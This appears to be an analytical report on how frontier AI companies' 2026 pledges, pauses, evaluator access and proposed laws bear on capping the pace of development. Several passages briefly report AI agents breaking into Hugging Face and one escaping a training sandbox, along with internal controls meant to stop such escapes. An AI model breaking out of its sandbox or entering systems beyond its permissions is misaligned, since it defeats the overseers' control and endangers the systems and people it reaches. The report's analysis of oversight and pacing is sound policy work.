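A legislature could avoid the problem by imposing the cap itself, so that companies wouldn't have to agree with one another. One of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred this approach. That expert thought major developers had already shown that they lack the incentive to avoid these risks, so the best policy is to regulate AI in advance.

Unlike an exemption, a statute can also penalize racing. The penalty deters racing only if it is large enough when multiplied by the chance of detection, and if developers expect the law to last. A company that thinks Congress will repeal a cap within a year may keep buying chips.

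No country can legally bind every developer in the world, but it may not need to. If a law binds two of the three developers to the cap, the third does best by capping too. If the law binds only one, each of the other two should cap only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will. When no developer is bound, each would need to be more than 87% sure of each rival. Neither result helps if the developers not bound by the law would race whatever the others did.

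A court could also impose a limit, which would require no agreement between competitors. In November 2026, four nonprofit organizations asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They argue that the companies are breaking the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's property. Four of the five companies are also defendants in a separate case for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

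## What AI developers pledged in 2026

Until a legislature or a court imposes a cap, each developer has only its rivals' words and conduct to go by. There was plenty of both in 2026. Companies endorsed a slower pace, let outside evaluators in, signed an accord with the White House and stopped some of their own training. A rival that is deciding whether to rely on one of these pledges needs to know what it limits, whether it lapses if others race, who would notice a breach, what a breach would cost, and whether the company has kept its word so far. In early December 2026, the answers for the main pledges were roughly these:

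| Pledge | What it limits | Does it depend on rivals? | Who could see a breach? | Cost of a breach | Kept so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy (revised in February) | Development without adequate safeguards | Yes, it applies only while Anthropic has a significant lead | Mainly Anthropic | Reputation and staff | No clear test yet |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI (September) | Nothing directly | Anthropic's doesn't; OpenAI followed Anthropic | The evaluators | Reputation and staff | In part |
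| OpenAI's pauses (August and September) | Some work on its latest models | No | Mainly OpenAI | Reputation | Yes, by its own account |
| White House accord (September) | Nothing about pace | Six companies signed together | Auditors, once hired | No legal penalty | First deadline is December 31 |
| Anthropic's delay (November) | The start of one training run | No | Mainly Anthropic | Reputation, and legal risk if it misled investors | Yes, by its own account |
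| OpenAI's common limits (November) | Capability | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Not in force |

### Willing to slow down if others do

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Hassabis said he would favor a pause if every company and country joined it. Amodei said there that an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. But he added that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he and Hassabis could settle the pace of AI between themselves, and he was confident they would work it out. Both men sounded willing to cap investment if other developers did. However, they gave up nothing by saying so, and a developer that planned to race could have said the same.

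A month later Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

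In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer with a lead can hold the frontier at the safety threshold while its rival catches up, so a pause that depends on being ahead makes some sense. But if every company adopted this policy and none had a significant lead, none would pause, however dangerous its systems were. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's revised promise is weaker than the old one, but it may be easier to believe, since rivals had reason to doubt that Anthropic would stop and let them overtake it.

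In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The signers argued that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). They were asking for the means to slow down later, and they couldn't commit their employers to anything.

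Employees can still penalize a breach by leaving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this pressure works in recruitment. When people who join Anthropic tell the companies they turned down that a responsible practice was the reason, those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

Amodei's first essay came in September, after AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed three steps:

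- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the step involving evaluators, the only one it could take alone. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz reported that Sacks wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know this was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

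Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety research "an extra year or two". But he accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than six to 12 months. On his own figures, American companies could not gain the time he wants even if they trusted one another completely, unless Chinese developers also slowed down or export controls lengthened the lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei says, which would allow a longer slowdown.

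### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Within a day, Altman called this voluntary step a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. But admitting evaluators doesn't force a company to slow down, so OpenAI's reply is weak evidence that rivals would match a cap that does.

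METR has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had just called for a slowdown, so the publication of this awkward finding is some evidence that outsiders can report what they see. The estimate compares Anthropic's pace only with its pace a year earlier, so it can't show whether the company had slowed down since September.

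thezvi credits both companies for letting evaluators in but writes that neither has given them full employee-like access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. That is one commentator's judgment. If it is right, evaluators may be missing the research that rivals most want to know about, since the methods that make a model more capable are also the ones a company most wants to keep secret.

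The White House accord could widen this kind of access. On December 3 officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set some dates, as CNA (2026) reported:

- By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

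The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could meet every deadline and still double its training compute in the same month. The accord is more useful as groundwork for a limit on pace, which auditors already working at all six companies could check if the companies later agreed to it.

### Pauses that companies made alone

OpenAI stopped some of its own work at least twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox (a closed training environment), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. Constantin reports that OpenAI later said this pause came "at a real competitive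 cost". OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Unlike the remarks at Davos, these pauses probably required OpenAI to give something up. But a company has good reason to stop training agents that keep breaking out, even if it intends to resume racing once it fixes the fault, so the pauses are better evidence of what OpenAI feared from its own systems than of how it would behave under a cap.

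Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said it did so to improve security and alignment, not because of an incident. The company has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research into making later models more capable.

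It is hard to say how much all this slows Anthropic down. A company working at twice last year's pace makes 104 weeks' worth of last year's progress in a year, or 92 if it makes no progress for six weeks. Anthropic will probably lose less than those 12 weeks' worth, because smaller-scale research continues and will recover part of the delay, as UA.News notes. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's calibration, waiting six weeks also lets it start a training run with about 17% more compute.

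Outsiders can see only some of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. The company did disclose, in the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. That risk binds the company much less in January, because it can honestly change its plans.

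Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) disagreed about how much the pause meant. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose the pause if it were a cover for racing. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders can't yet tell which matters more.

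Anthropic also had commercial reasons for what it did. A company trying to win a race still wants to protect its weights, because a thief gets the benefit of its investment for almost nothing. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9. The essay appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reports, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the close. The rise doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, but there is no sign that investors saw it as a serious loss.

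If one developer in the three-developer game is certain to cap, the confidence the others need before they cap falls from about 87% to 75%. Anthropic's delay would have this full effect only if rivals expected it to last as long as the race does. They have seen Anthropic give up some time once, and Anthropic will decide for itself when to resume. In Gan's model, rivals may even speed up when a lab slows down.

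An agreement would specify what each developer has to do and what happens if one doesn't comply. Anthropic, by contrast, asked its rivals for nothing in return for the delay, so the delay is poor evidence of whether Anthropic would keep a mutual cap if it suspected them of cheating, or whether its rivals would keep one.

### A limit without a number

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin observes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that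 broke it.

OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A cap has to solve this same problem. To address it, the company is publishing its own progress in perplexity, the measure that Pachocki wants to use for common limits.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports figures Pachocki released in November that suggest where a limit might go. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. OpenAI's model began to solve open problems in mathematics once its score reached about 0.76, and the company expects more "transformative capabilities" somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki proposes no number, but a limit meant to hold developers back until they can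 monitor such a model would presumably be just above 0.70.

Publishing these scores is a real concession because it gives rivals information that OpenAI would normally keep to itself. But the test data comes from OpenAI's internal code, so another developer can't score its own model on it unless OpenAI shares it. A developer that had the data could also train on it, which would spoil the test. For now, the scores show rivals where OpenAI says it stands without helping OpenAI find out where they are.

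According to the statement, OpenAI would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of their future. Altman and Brockman want every frontier lab to make this commitment. In practice, a company that makes it can keep investing for as long as it believes that people will stay in control, even though the promise is unconditional and sounds stronger than a cap.

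### No cap on compute or spending

None of these pledges limits a developer's total compute or total spending. Anthropic's delay concerns one start date, OpenAI's pauses concerned particular kinds of work, and the common limits would apply to what a model can do. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap on the compute for capabilities research remains a proposal, and even if adopted, it would not limit total spending.

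Meanwhile, investment has grown very fast. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion, as Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported. At the end of September, just over two weeks after Altman endorsed a slower pace, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share sale.

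These figures don't show that anyone broke a pledge. The four companies made most of their plans before September. The totals also include buildings, equipment for ordinary cloud customers and chips that run existing models, so a developer could buy more chips every month and still hold back its research.

The companies' spending plans affect how far rivals can trust a promise to hold back. The more chips a company owns, the faster it could move them to training and break a limit on research. It also has to earn a return on what it spent, and a more capable model may look like the quickest way to do that. A developer that expected a long period of restraint would probably want less capacity than one that expected a race. However, customer demand is strong enough to explain much of the building, so the spending plans aren't enough to tell whether the companies expect restraint or a race.

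### Proposals to make pacing a legal duty

Amodei does not expect voluntary steps to be enough. Two of the five principles for legislation in his second essay would directly affect the pace of development. One would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. The other would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards. UA.News reports that Amodei also considered a legal limit on the compute that companies devote to capabilities, but he prefers capability thresholds.

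Capability thresholds put no ceiling on investment, so companies could keep building the capacity for a race. But they cover progress from better algorithms, which a limit on compute would miss. They are also harder to apply before training begins, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until after training.

The legal waiting period would be at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic is trying out on itself. It might well constrain the company, which released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and its next Fable and Mythos models 48 days later. A 60-day wait would have been longer than that gap, if those models counted as a large enough advance. Anthropic is asking for a stricter rule than it follows alone, as one would expect of a developer that prefers to cap if its rivals do.

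Critics see the proposals as an attempt to write rules that protect the market leader. In October, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it, according to UA.News. The suspicion is more plausible for audits and embedded evaluators, which cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. A waiting period for the most capable models instead holds back the leading companies while others catch up.

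AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. An American pacing law would bind all the main American companies, so they would no longer have to trust one another. It would not bind Chinese developers, so legislators would face the same limit of six to 12 months that Amodei describes for voluntary pacing.

According to ABC News, Amodei ranks the possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left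 each side its deterrent. The comparison assumes that both sides can measure what they have capped, and inspectors would find it much harder to measure how quickly an AI system is improving its successor than to count missiles.
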